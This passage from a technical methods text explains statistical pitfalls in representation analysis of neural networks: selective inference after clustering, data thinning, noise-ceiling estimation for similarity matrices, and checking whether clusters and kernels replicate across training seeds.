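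The method selects the k with the highest combined score. Unlike ordinary stability, this score can favor k = 1. With a little noise, cutting uniform points in half adds almost nothing to the score, because each half is also uniform and has its own stable cut. The score can also detect a k that is too small. In the example with two close groups and one distant group, k = 2 merges the close pair, and the merged cluster contains a stable partition, which lowers the score.

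The criterion is harder to apply to nested groups. If a layer separates animals from tools and also birds from mammals, the division into animals and tools scores lower because it contains finer groups, even though both levels are real.

### Why testing the difference between clusters fails

Researchers often try to confirm clusters by testing whether their means differ. On the 1,000 uniform points, the two clusters have means of 0.25 and 0.75, and a t-test gives t = 55, with a p-value of practically zero. But a t-test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data, and here k-means created the difference by putting the low numbers in one cluster and the high numbers in the other.

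Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, found that an ordinary test wrongly reported a difference between clusters in 85 to 100 percent of simulated datasets that had none, depending on the setting. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, found the same problem with confidence intervals. When they clustered data without any signal, intervals that should have contained the true difference 90 percent of the time did so 37 percent of the time. Coverage was close to 90 percent when the clusters were strongly separated, so the error is largest when there are no separate groups, which is the case researchers most need to detect.

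Splitting the items into two halves does not remove the bias. Suppose the researcher clusters half A, assigns the items of half B to those clusters, and tests for a difference in means in B only. The assignment still uses the same values as the test. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cut from A is at 0.5, the items of B below the cut average 0.25 and those above it 0.75. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed in simulations that the test remains severely biased after such a split. This does not invalidate the split-half ARI, which measures whether clustering each half gives the same boundary, not whether the cluster means differ.

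### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects the test by taking the clustering step into account. Gao and colleagues ask how often the means would be this far apart among all datasets that would have produced the same two clusters, if the true means were equal:

p = P(distance between cluster means ≥ observed distance | the algorithm returns these clusters)

To compute the p-value, the method moves the two clusters toward and away from each other along the line between their means, keeping the shape of each unchanged, and finds the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one example the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is the probability of a distance above 4 divided by the probability of one above 2.8. An ordinary test omits the division, which ignores the fact that these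 two clusters would not have been compared if the distance were below 2.8. The full calculation also holds fixed the direction of the difference and the rest of the data. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to test one feature at a time, which could be a single unit of a layer.

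These calculations require the noise covariance, which describes how much the units vary and correlate within a true group. Estimates from the clusters are too small because k-means makes clusters compact. In simulations by Chen and Gao, using this estimate produced false positives in 16.1 percent of cases at the 5 percent level. Estimates from all the data are too large when real groups exist, and with this estimate the test detected only 18 percent of real differences, compared with 78 percent with the true covariance.

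Chen and Gao avoid the estimate by holding the overall mean and covariance of the two clusters fixed. Under that constraint, they rearrange the items at random and keep only the arrangements for which the algorithm returns the same clusters. The p-value is the share of the kept arrangements in which the clusters are at least as well separated as in the real data. The method works with any clustering algorithm that always gives the same result on the same data.

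One example used language-model text embeddings of 75 reviews of birth-control drugs, all with a rating of 4 or lower out of 10. K-means with k = 2 divided them into clusters of 41 and 34. An ordinary test for a difference between the clusters gave p = 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the selective test gave p = 0.14. On 300 reviews of drugs for birth control, depression and acne, k-means largely recovered the three conditions, and the selective test showed a difference between every pair of clusters (p ≤ 0.005).

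The method assumes that items are independent and normally distributed around their means, and sentences from the same document violate the independence assumption. When used after average-linkage hierarchical clustering, the method also gave too many false positives on heavy-tailed data, which is a concern for layers with a few extreme activations.

### Data thinning

Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, divide each measurement into two parts instead of dividing the items. For a normally distributed value x with known noise variance σ², and a chosen fraction f between 0 and 1:

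x₁ = f·x + random noise with variance f(1 − f)σ²

x₂ = x − x₁

The two parts, x₁ and x₂, add up to x and are statistically independent. The researcher clusters the items using x₁ and tests for a difference using x₂. Every item then has a cluster label from x₁ and an independent measurement in x₂, which splitting the items cannot provide.

The two parts are independent only if the researcher uses the correct σ². If f is 0.5 and the researcher assumes half the true variance, the parts have a correlation of 0.33, and some of the noise that shaped the clusters reappears in the test. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) argues that data containing several groups require a separate decomposition for each group. The researcher would then need to know something about the groups before looking for them.

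Researchers studying a network can often avoid this problem by collecting repeated measurements. With 100 sentences per word, they can cluster the words using averages over 50 sentences and test the difference between clusters using the other 50. The two sets are independent, without any assumption about σ², as long as they share no documents or templates.

### When a continuum is the better description

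A valid test can still find a difference where there are no separate groups. The test by Chen and Gao checks whether all items in two clusters share one true mean. If a layer arranges animals by size, from "mouse" to "whale", their true means differ, and with enough data the test will report a difference between the small and the large ones. Thinning and repeated sentences have the same limitation. All three methods rule out noise as the source of a difference, but not a gradual change across the items.

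Separate groups have few items between them. To look for such a gap, a researcher can draw a line between two centers found in half A and project items from half B onto it. Items from A could show a false gap, because k-means may have placed its boundary where they were sparse by chance. In the uniform example, the middle fifth of the line contains 20 percent of the items, while in the example with a gap it contains none. Real data usually fall between these two cases, and reference data without clusters show how large a dip in the middle can arise by chance.

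A continuum is the better description if there is no such dip, the clustering is no more stable than the references, and the items that change cluster lie near the boundary. Evenly spread data also have no natural number of clusters, so each increase in k only cuts the range into smaller pieces.

In that case the researcher should report each item's position along the direction instead of a cluster label, and check the positions by correlating those computed from two halves of the sentences. Splitting uniformly distributed points at the midpoint into two clusters preserves 75 percent of their variance but loses the order within each cluster. "Goat" might share a label with "mouse" but not with "sheep", even though goats and sheep are almost the same size.

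Clusters can still usefully summarize continuous data. Nakuci and Rahnev list reducing the number of dimensions among the reasons to cluster, and for that purpose the boundaries need not be natural. Von Luxburg says that if k-means has to split a long, irregular cluster, it hardly matters whether it makes five pieces or seven. A layer can also contain both separate groups and continuous variation. For example, there may be a clear gap between animals and tools, and a gradual ordering by size among the animals.

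## Estimating a noise ceiling

The reliability of the measurements determines the noise ceiling. In the first example, two kernels correlated at 0.60 and the ceiling was 0.75. The reliability of kernels built from 100 sentences per word was also 0.75.

### Deriving the ceiling

As in the split-half check, each entry of a measured RDM is the sum of a true value T, with variance τ², and an unrelated error E, with variance ε² for the full sample. The reliability R is τ² / (τ² + ε²).

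In the simplest case, a researcher compares this RDM with a prediction that contains no noise, such as a matrix with 0 for two words from the same group and 1 for an animal and a tool. The best possible prediction is T itself, and its correlation with the measured RDM is

corr(T, T + E) = τ² / (τ · √(τ² + ε²)) = √R

For a reliability of 0.75, the ceiling is 0.87. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* proves that no prediction made without access to the noise can exceed this ceiling.

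When the researcher compares two measured RDMs, A and B, both contain errors. If these errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the RDMs can agree only through their true values. With ρ for the correlation between those true values,

observed correlation = ρ · √(R_A · R_B)

The ceiling is √(R_A · R_B), the result when ρ = 1. Dividing the observed agreement by the ceiling gives an estimate of ρ, a step psychologists call the correction for attenuation. If two kernels each have a reliability of 0.75, the ceiling is also 0.75, so the observed agreement of 0.60 is corrected to 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

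The same formula can show that noise does not explain a low correlation. Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text before test questions and measured how much it changed each model's accuracy on each question. These changes were almost uncorrelated between models. On one benchmark, noise would have multiplied a true correlation by at least 0.75, so a true value of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. The models therefore differed in which questions the added text affected.

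### Reliability is a share of variance

Although a split-half reliability looks like a correlation, it is the share of variance in the data that a perfect prediction could explain. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) warn against using the reliability itself as the maximum correlation. Their literature review suggests that this is the most common way to interpret such ceilings.

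Using the reliability as the ceiling instead of its square root makes a model look better than it is, because the reliability is the smaller number. The table shows three calculations for a noise-free prediction that correlates at 0.65 with an RDM of reliability 0.75.

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.87 | None, because it divides a correlation by a share of variance |
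| 0.65 / √0.75 | 0.75 | Share of the highest possible correlation |
| 0.65² / 0.75 | 0.56 | Share of the explainable variance |

The error from dividing by the reliability instead of its square root grows as reliability falls. At a reliability of 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, so a prediction that correlates at 0.25 reaches half of the ceiling and explains a quarter of the explainable variance. Dividing by the reliability would make that prediction seem perfect. For a correlation between two measured kernels that both have a reliability of 0.75, however, dividing by 0.75 is correct, because the ceiling is the square root of 0.75 × 0.75.

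A related mistake is to read a correctly normalized correlation as a share of variance. *TRIBE* (2025), which describes a model that predicts brain scans of people watching films, divides its correlations by the square root of the reliability and obtains an average of 0.54 of the ceiling. It then describes this as 54 percent of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of 0.54, or about 29 percent.

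*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) reports the share of explainable variance directly. The study used two small language models and 18 versions of them that had been trained further, mostly by other research groups. It tested whether anything measurable before the further training could predict which math problems the versions would improve on, among those the original model rarely solved. The best single predictor correlated with the average improvement at 0.52 for one original model and 0.45 for the other. With ceilings of 0.95 and 0.91, these predictors accounted for 30 and 24 percent of the explainable variance.

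### Upper and lower ceilings for RDMs

When a study has one RDM per participant, a researcher may want to know how well a single prediction could match them on average. The usual method, published by Nili and colleagues in 2014, gives two bounds. The upper bound is the average correlation between each participant's RDM and the mean RDM of all participants. The lower bound instead uses the mean RDM of the other participants. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains that the upper bound is too high because each participant is part of the mean, and the lower bound is too low because its mean contains less data.

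The size of both errors is easy to calculate for n networks in place of participants. Suppose the entries of each network's RDM have variance 1, of which a share r is common to all the networks and the rest is unrelated between them. The best single prediction correlates with each RDM at √r. The mean RDM contains 1/n of every network's own deviations, and therefore

upper bound = √(r + (1 − r)/n)

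lower bound = r / √(r + (1 − r)/(n − 1))

| Shared variance r | True ceiling | Bounds with 5 networks | Bounds with 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.53 | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.87 |

If the RDMs are pure noise, the upper bound is still 1/√n, or 0.45 for five networks. A researcher who reports only this bound could wrongly conclude that a prediction fails to capture real structure. The overlap is even larger in *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles*, whose upper bound is the correlation between the average of five repetitions and the average of all ten, including those five. Pure noise would give an upper bound of 0.71 in that case.

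The lower bound is the safer reference for claiming that a prediction falls short, and Schütt tests models against it. But a model's score as a percentage of the lower bound overstates how close the model comes to the true ceiling. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) compared vision models with scalp recordings (EEG) of 61 people looking at photographs of Berlin streets. The best model's RDM correlated with the participants' RDMs at 0.098, which is 51 percent of the lower bound of 0.193. By the formula above, that lower bound with 61 participants implies a true ceiling of about 0.22. The model reaches about 44 percent of this ceiling and so explains about a fifth of the reliable variance, the same share that Tan and Deng report.

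### Where the common estimators go wrong

The formulas for the two bounds assume that every repeat contains the same signal. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues worked out what happens when the signal varies between repeats. They studied encoding models, which predict the response of each recorded point in the brain from a stimulus, usually with a separate fit for each person. They derived closed formulas for four common estimators, analyzed a fifth without one, and compared the results with simulations and three sets of brain recordings.

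| Estimator | How it works | Same signal in every repeat | Signal varies between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Correlate two half-averages, apply Spearman-Brown, take the square root | Correct if noise is equal and the number of repeats is even | Too low, by an amount proportional to 1/n |
| Across-repeat variance | Estimate the noise from the spread between repeats and subtract it | Correct | Too low, by an amount proportional to 1/n |
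| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlate one repeat with the mean of the others | Too low, but approaches the ceiling | Too low, even with unlimited repeats |
| Correlation with the full mean | Correlate one repeat with the mean of all | Usually too high, but approaches the ceiling | Too low once there are enough repeats |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Fit a linear model that predicts one repeat from the others | Too low | Can reach the ceiling in theory, but too low in practice |

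The split-half and variance methods estimate the ceiling for predicting the average of all repeats, and the other three estimate it for predicting a single repeat. The variance method needs no splitting. Suppose the average of ten repeats has a variance of 1.0 across stimuli, and single repeats of the same stimulus have a variance of 2.5 around their mean. Noise then accounts for 2.5 / 10 = 0.25 of the variance of the average. The remaining 0.75 is signal, so the ceiling is √(0.75 / 1.0) = 0.87.

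Differences between people explain most of the underestimates. If two people's brains respond to both faces and voices, but one responds more to faces, the group mean matches neither exactly. An encoding model fitted to each person can match both, so it can score above a ceiling derived from the mean. In simulations with such differences, even the correlation with the full group mean, which researchers use as an upper bound, fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight repeats.

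The estimated noise ceiling can also be too high. When the signal is weak and there are few stimuli, split-half and variance estimates vary widely. Researchers set the negative estimates to zero but leave the overestimates unchanged, which biases the average upward.

Maier and colleagues recommend the variance method for averaged repeats. For single repeats with the same signal, they recommend the leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and the correlation with the full mean as an upper bound. If the signal varies, a researcher should use separate data to choose the highest leave-one-out estimate and treat it as a lower bound. The normalized score is then an interval, which runs from 0.40 to 0.80 for a raw score of 0.40 and a lower bound of 0.50. The top of the interval can never exceed 1.

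These conclusions apply to networks when a researcher fits a separate mapping to each one, for example to predict its units from those of another network. They matter less for a single predicted RDM, which cannot adapt to individual networks either. Maier and colleagues note that RDM comparisons therefore do not have this particular bias.

### The model's own reliability

Networks trained from different seeds make different predictions, but neuroscientists usually treat a network's predictions as noise-free because a trained network gives the same output every time. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, instead use the formula for two noisy measurements. They estimate the brain's reliability from repeated recordings and the model's reliability from the agreement between networks with different initial weights. They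 call the resulting ceiling, √(R_A · R_B), the integrated reliability.

A score well below this ceiling means that the model and the brain really differ. A score that reaches the ceiling may mean that the model is fundamentally right or that unreliable measurements are hiding its faults. Telling these apart requires more reliable data and models. Chen and Bonner also compared image networks with brain scans one principal component at a time. The similarity dropped quickly after the largest components, although many of the smaller ones were reliable in both the networks and the brains.

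Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, show how much a model's own unreliability can lower the noise ceiling. People rated how authentic AI-generated images looked, and the average ratings had a reliability of 0.67, which gave a ceiling of 0.82. The researchers then trained ten versions of each of six models to predict the ratings. Predictions from different versions of the same model correlated at 0.81 to 0.91, which lowered the ceiling to between 0.74 and 0.78. One of the most consistent models was also one of the least accurate, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.51. The researchers trained only a small network on top of a fixed one, so the versions might have differed more if the whole network had been retrained.

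The average correlation between pairs of networks estimates the reliability of a single network. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* instead uses the correlation between each network's RDM and the mean RDM of the others. With many networks, this correlation approaches the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 would appear as nearly 0.80 and the ceiling would be too high. The paper squares the corresponding correlation for its human participants, and squaring would also correct the value for networks.

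If the researcher fits a mapping between the two sides, the ceiling also depends on that mapping. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* predicts activity in one part of the brain from noisy measurements of another. A mapping that relies on noisier inputs makes less reliable predictions, which lowers its ceiling, so the study calculates a separate ceiling for every model. Comparing models only by the ratio of score to ceiling could favor one with unreliable predictions.

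### Correcting agreement between networks

The same method applies when both sides are networks. Vicidomini compared how 14 language models arrange their directions for truth, and built each model's matrix four times with different samples of sentences on 33 kinds of fact. The average correlation between the six pairs of matrices is the model's reliability. It needs no Spearman-Brown correction because every matrix uses a full-sized sample.

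The models' reliabilities ranged from 0.764 to 0.917. The corrected agreement averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983 across pairs. With typical reliabilities near 0.87, that average corresponds to an observed agreement of about 0.70, so the correction added roughly 0.10.

These reliabilities cover only the kinds of fact that each model knows reasonably well. For OLMo-2-1B, only 13 of the 33 kinds qualified, and restricting the matrix to them raised its reliability from 0.586 to 0.905. Agreement between two models can be measured only on the kinds of fact that both know, so ideally a researcher would recalculate both reliabilities on that shared set.

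The two models in a comparison also need separate samples of sentences. If both kernels use the same sentences, their errors may be similar, which raises the agreement but not the ceiling. For example, two kernels that each have a reliability of 0.75, and whose true values correlate at 0.80, would show an agreement of 0.60 if their errors were unrelated. If their errors correlate at 0.50, the agreement rises by 0.25 × 0.50 to 0.725, and the corrected value becomes 0.97 instead of 0.80. Vicidomini found a small inflation of this kind for one pair of models, 0.035 with a standard error of 0.016.

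Improvements from further training correlated at only 0.25 between Duan's two original models, across 152 problems. The ceilings for predicting each model's average improvement were 0.90 and 0.91. Each ceiling is already the square root of a reliability, so the ceiling for the correlation between the models is their product, 0.82. Dividing 0.25 by 0.82 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.31, so noise explains little of the difference between the models.

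### When a ceiling misleads

When the noise ceiling is low, small errors in the reliabilities can greatly change the corrected agreement. If two kernels each have an estimated reliability of 0.25, their ceiling is 0.25, and an observed correlation of 0.23 becomes a corrected agreement of 0.92. If the true reliabilities are 0.35, the corrected value is only 0.66. Small samples can easily cause an error of 0.10 in a reliability estimate. A report should therefore give the observed agreement and both reliabilities next to the corrected value, as Vicidomini does, along with a range for the corrected value obtained by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data.

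**Ratios above 1.** The ratio of score to ceiling exceeds 1 when the estimated ceiling is lower than the observed score. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) found this at some points in the brain and attributed it to random noise. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* avoided such ratios by setting a minimum ceiling of 0.3, chosen because it gave the most normally distributed results. A fixed minimum hides the problem and makes scores at unreliable points look lower. A few ratios slightly above 1 are unavoidable when the true value is close to 1. Many such ratios, or a very large one, suggest that the assumptions are wrong, for example because the two sides of the comparison share errors.

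Any error common to all repeats counts as signal and raises the noise ceiling. In the data that Tan and Deng used, every participant saw the same 28 street scenes in one block of trials and another 28 in a second block. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) that only separated the two blocks correlated with the brain data at 0.22, or 78 percent of the ceiling's lower bound. After the researchers subtracted the average response in each block, the correlation was −0.01.

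Duan found a subtler case. Every version's improvement is its accuracy minus the original model's accuracy on the same problem, so if the estimate for the original model is too low by chance, all the versions seem to improve on that problem. When he used a separate estimate of the original model's accuracy for each half of the versions, the ceilings fell from 0.89 to 0.80 and from 0.90 to 0.84. He had already left versions derived from one another out of this calculation because they could raise the ceiling in a similar way. Shared sentence templates also raise the ceiling for kernels. In the earlier example, they raised the reliability from 0.25 to 0.75, and thus the ceiling for a noise-free prediction from 0.50 to 0.87.

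Reliability can differ between sets of items because it depends on how much the true values vary as well as on the size of the errors. ERP Info's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* describes two hypothetical researchers who measure reaction times. The careless one tests people at different times of day and ignores whether they are tired or hungry. This makes the participants differ more from one another, so the careless researcher gets the higher reliability.

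Large differences between animals and tools raise the reliability of a kernel that covers both. Suppose the error variance is 0.25 for every pair of words, and the true values have a variance of 0.75 over all pairs but only 0.05 over pairs of animals. The ceiling for a noise-free prediction is then 0.87 for the full kernel and 0.41 for the animals alone. A researcher studying the arrangement within a group needs a separate ceiling for that group.

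**Scores other than correlations.** The square-root formulas are derived from how errors affect a correlation, so they don't apply to the ARI, CKA or mutual nearest neighbors. For those scores, a researcher can measure a network's agreement with itself on two separate samples of sentences and report this value beside the agreement between networks. Dividing the agreement between networks by the self-agreement is misleading if the score has a high chance baseline. For example, a CKA of 0.82 between networks is 91 percent of a self-agreement of 0.90. But if unrelated networks score 0.80, then 0.82 is only a fifth of the way from chance to self-agreement.

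### Which variation to include

A noise ceiling depends on what the researcher counts as noise. If two networks process identical sentences and the claim concerns only those sentences, there is almost no measurement noise and the ceiling is 1. A lower ceiling makes sense only when the sentences or the networks are treated as a sample from a larger population.

The entries of the kernel in the earlier example have a variance of 0.5 from structure that every training run would learn, 0.4 from structure specific to one run, and 0.1 from the choice of sentences. Suppose a prediction based on word meanings has a correlation of 0.64 with this kernel.

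| Repeats used for the ceiling | Reliability | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, same network | 0.9 | 0.95 | 67% | How much of this network's stable structure does the prediction capture? |
| New sentences, other training seeds | 0.5 | 0.71 | 91% | How much of the structure common to all training runs could it capture? |

The ceiling from new sentences is appropriate for monitoring this one network, because the structure specific to the network is real and the prediction misses some of it. The ceiling from other seeds is better for testing a theory about what this kind of training produces, since no general theory could predict the chance features of one run. The second percentage assumes that the prediction matches only the structure shared across seeds. Comparing the prediction with several networks would test that assumption.

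The difference between the two ceilings can be large. For the two original models in Duan's study, sampling noise made up only 5 and 7 percent of the variance in a single version's improvements, while structure common to the versions made up 28 and 36 percent. Most of the variance was specific to one version but would have appeared again if he had retested that version. For the first model, this implies a ceiling of about 0.97 for predicting a single version if only sampling counts as noise, and about 0.53 if differences between versions count too.

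The choice also affects comparisons between two networks. If the networks have different designs, reliability across seeds is appropriate. Suppose that, for each design, two networks of that design correlate at 0.5, and that networks of different designs correlate at 0.4. The corrected similarity between the two designs' typical kernels is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80.

If the networks differ only in their seed, a ceiling based on reliability across seeds is circular. The observed agreement and the reliability are both the same 0.5, so their ratio is 1 however little the networks share. The ceiling must instead come from measuring each network again on new sentences. If that gives a reliability of 0.9 for both networks, the corrected agreement is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, so a little over half of each network's stable variance is common to both.

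## Repeating clusters and kernels across training seeds

Structure that depends on the training seed can pass any split-half check, so the only direct test is to train the network again.

### What a new training seed changes

A new training seed changes the network's initial weights, but what else it changes depends on the training code. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, ten image networks started from different weights but saw the same pictures in the same order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten training runs for each of five sizes of language model. Their code also uses the seed to shuffle documents before joining them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so each run sees different sequences built from the same collection. In other studies the seed also controls dropout, random changes to the colors of images, or which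 parts of an input the network has to fill in.

A report should list what the seed changed, because networks that saw the data in the same order may agree partly for that reason. A researcher can separate the effect of data order from that of initial weights by training nine networks, one for each combination of three data orders and three sets of initial weights. Of the 36 pairs of networks, nine share only their initial weights, nine share only their data order, and 18 share neither.

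Which training stages the models share also matters. The 100 copies of BERT that Ding and colleagues studied all inherited the structure from the same first stage of training, so their agreement is no evidence that a model trained from scratch would have it.

### Separating it from the analysis seed

If a researcher runs k-means once on each of two networks and the results differ, the difference could come from the training or from the random starting centers. A nested design separates these two sources by training several networks and clustering each one several times.

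Yamaguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *ChemoMAE*, applied this design to scans of 49 pieces of wood from historical Japanese buildings. Their network learns a representation of the near-infrared spectrum at each pixel, and k-means then groups the pixels into eight clusters to give a map of regions for each piece. They trained the network three times and ran k-means three times on each trained network, which gave nine maps of every piece.

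| Pairs of maps | Number of pairs | Mean ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained network, different k-means seeds | 9 | 0.772 |
| Different trained networks | 27 | 0.714 |

The ARI falls 0.228 short of perfect agreement when only the k-means seed changes, and 0.286 short when the network changes as well. About four fifths of the disagreement therefore appears without any retraining. With only one map per network, the researchers would have seen an ARI of about 0.71 and could have blamed training for all of the disagreement. The four-fifths estimate is rough, because the ARI doesn't divide into parts as a variance does and there are only three trained networks.

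Each k-means run in this study used a single random start. Keeping the best of many starts would probably have raised the first ARI, and perhaps the second. It makes sense to add starts until repeated clusterings of one network nearly agree before comparing networks. If they never agree that closely, the researcher can average the ARI between two networks over several analysis seeds.

The regions of the maps that Yamaguchi and Matsuo interpreted as degraded reappeared consistently, while interior regions with small spectral differences changed more between runs. Agreement was lower on new wood. When they held out about a fifth of the pieces at a time, retrained the network and clustered again, the ARI on the held-out pieces averaged 0.504. The smaller training sets in this test may have contributed to the drop, but a claim about wood in general should use the lower figure.

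### Stable categories, unstable images

Kernels need no analysis seed, so they are easier to compare across training runs. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020) compared ten networks that sorted small photographs into ten categories, with accuracies between 84.4 and 85.9 percent. The researchers showed every network the same 1,000 test images, 100 per category, and built an RDM of 499,500 pairwise distances for each layer. They squared the correlation between the RDMs of each pair of networks to get the share of variance the two RDMs have in common.

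The networks were very similar in the first layer but shared only 44 percent of the variance in the last. When the researchers averaged the 100 images of each category and compared only the distances between the ten category centers, the shared variance rose to 88 percent. The centers of randomly mixed groups of images agreed significantly less, so averaging alone does not explain the increase. The networks therefore differed mostly in how they arranged images within a category. Training on category labels rewards a network for separating cats from trucks but does not specify which cats should lie close together.

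The figures depend on the distance measure and the network. With Euclidean distances instead of correlation distances, the same networks shared 74 percent of the variance in distances between images and 95 percent in distances between centers. AlexNet networks, which are larger, shared 62 percent across seeds in their least consistent layer and 84 percent in the next-to-last one. These percentages are squared correlations, so 44 percent corresponds to an ordinary RDM correlation of 0.67.

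Agreement between seeds was high after the first pass through the training images and fell as the networks improved. Shared variance and accuracy correlated at −0.91 during training. High agreement can therefore mean that the networks have learned very little and still mostly reflect similarities in the inputs.

### Clusters that score alike but differ

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) found the low ARI between training runs in a similar test with clusters. They trained image networks on 13 broad categories, each made up of four narrower ones that the networks never saw as labels. They then clustered the images within each broad category to see whether the narrower ones would reappear. All three training runs recovered the narrower categories about equally well, even though their clusters agreed poorly with each other.

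The clustering method is deterministic, so the analysis seed cannot explain the differences between the clusters. The method could still exaggerate small differences in the representations, because a tiny change can alter an early merge and everything that follows from it. Comparing the kernels as well would show whether the representations differ as much as the clusters do.

Runs can have equal scores and still agree poorly with each other. Suppose a category contains two subclasses of equal size, and each run assigns 75 percent of a large set of images to the right one. Each run then has an ARI of 0.25 with the true subclasses. If the runs' mistakes are unrelated, two runs agree on 62.5 percent of the images, and the ARI between them is only 0.06, the product of their ARIs with the truth. If each run were right for 95 percent of the images, the ARI with the truth would be 0.81 and the ARI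 between runs would be 0.66.

We should therefore expect low agreement between runs wherever the clusters match the true subclasses only weakly. The exception Nguyen and Kornblith found is consistent with this. When they assigned subclasses to broad categories at random, so that each category mixed unrelated things, the late layers separated the subclasses much better, and the clusters in those layers also agreed well between runs. Where true labels exist, the product is a useful reference. Agreement well above it suggests that the runs share errors, perhaps because they all group images by background.

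### A pattern that recurs with different contents

The blocks in the six-word kernel were groups of similar inputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied blocks of similar layers by computing linear CKA between every pair of layers within an image network. In very deep or wide networks, many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. Networks trained from different seeds also had such blocks, but the layers in one network's block had little similarity to those in another's.

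A small number of images explained both observations. Within the block, one principal component accounted for most of the variance, and a few images had values on it orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another. When the researchers left out the 10 percent of images with the largest values, the blocks disappeared in all three runs they examined, though leaving out 1 percent was enough in one run.

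They confirmed the role of color with artificial images. A plain blue image strongly activated the layers of the first network, while a plain white one did not. The second network showed the reverse. Randomly changing the colors of the training images weakened the blocks.

The block of similar layers found in large networks of this kind replicates across seeds, but its response to blue backgrounds does not, even though the first network alone gave clear evidence for it. The broader claim that each network picks up some simple property common in its data also held up. In networks trained on tissue scans, that property was sometimes a clear pink background. A replication check should therefore specify whether it requires only the pattern to recur or its contents too.

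Dominant images also distort comparisons between networks. When one component accounts for nearly all the variance in both layers, linear CKA is close to the squared cosine between the two components' values over the inputs. A low score may then mean only that the networks respond to different extreme images, and it contains almost no information about the other 90 percent of the images. Researchers can remove the images that dominate either network from both kernels and report the score with and without them.

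### Language models trained from several seeds

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) shows that a conclusion can fail to replicate even when the kernel behind it replicates. The researchers trained small language models on an artificial language with 13 words. Some models learned to predict the next token, and others learned from labels whether a sentence was grammatical. The researchers trained ten models of each kind from different initial weights and compared each model's RDM with brain scans of 102 people learning the same language. This produced a map for each model of how well it matched activity in each part of the brain.

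| Model | RDM correlation between seeds (layers 1 and 2) | Brain-map correlation between seeds (layers 1 and 2) | Runs with a significant match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.87, 0.86 | 10 of 10 |
| Grammar judgment | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.11, 0.13 | 4 of 10 |

The grammar models had slightly more reproducible kernels but far less reproducible brain maps. This is possible because an RDM correlation of 0.77 still leaves about 40 percent of the variance unshared, and the match with the brain may depend on a small part of the kernel. A third kind of model, which learned grammar from rewards, had RDM correlations of 0.73 and 0.70, and none of its ten runs matched the brain significantly. To test whether a conclusion holds across seeds, the researcher has to repeat the whole analysis for every seed, including the steps that come after computing the kernel.

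Researchers studying larger models trained on ordinary text can use public sets of repeated runs instead of training their own. The set from van der Wal and colleagues covers models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and includes 154 checkpoints from each run. They also list 25 runs of BERT, known as the MultiBERTs, and ten runs of GPT-2 in two sizes. Ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters were not public when they compiled the list.

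Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds in their models, but individual answers were not. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, was about 0.5 at the end of training. As with the image networks, agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the models' representations. The classifiers did about equally well for every seed, and the researchers conclude that the representations remain similar. But two models can contain the same information and have different kernels. Comparing the public models' kernels directly would test for this.

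### Ten networks, 45 pairs

Ten networks form 45 pairs, but these are not 45 independent observations, because each network belongs to nine pairs. A single unusual network lowers nine values at once. Suppose the agreement between networks i and j is

s_ij = m + a_i + a_j + e_ij

where m is the overall mean, a_i describes how typical network i is, and e_ij is specific to the pair. If a has variance α² and e has variance ε², the mean over all pairs of n networks has variance

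4α²/n + 2ε²/(n(n − 1))

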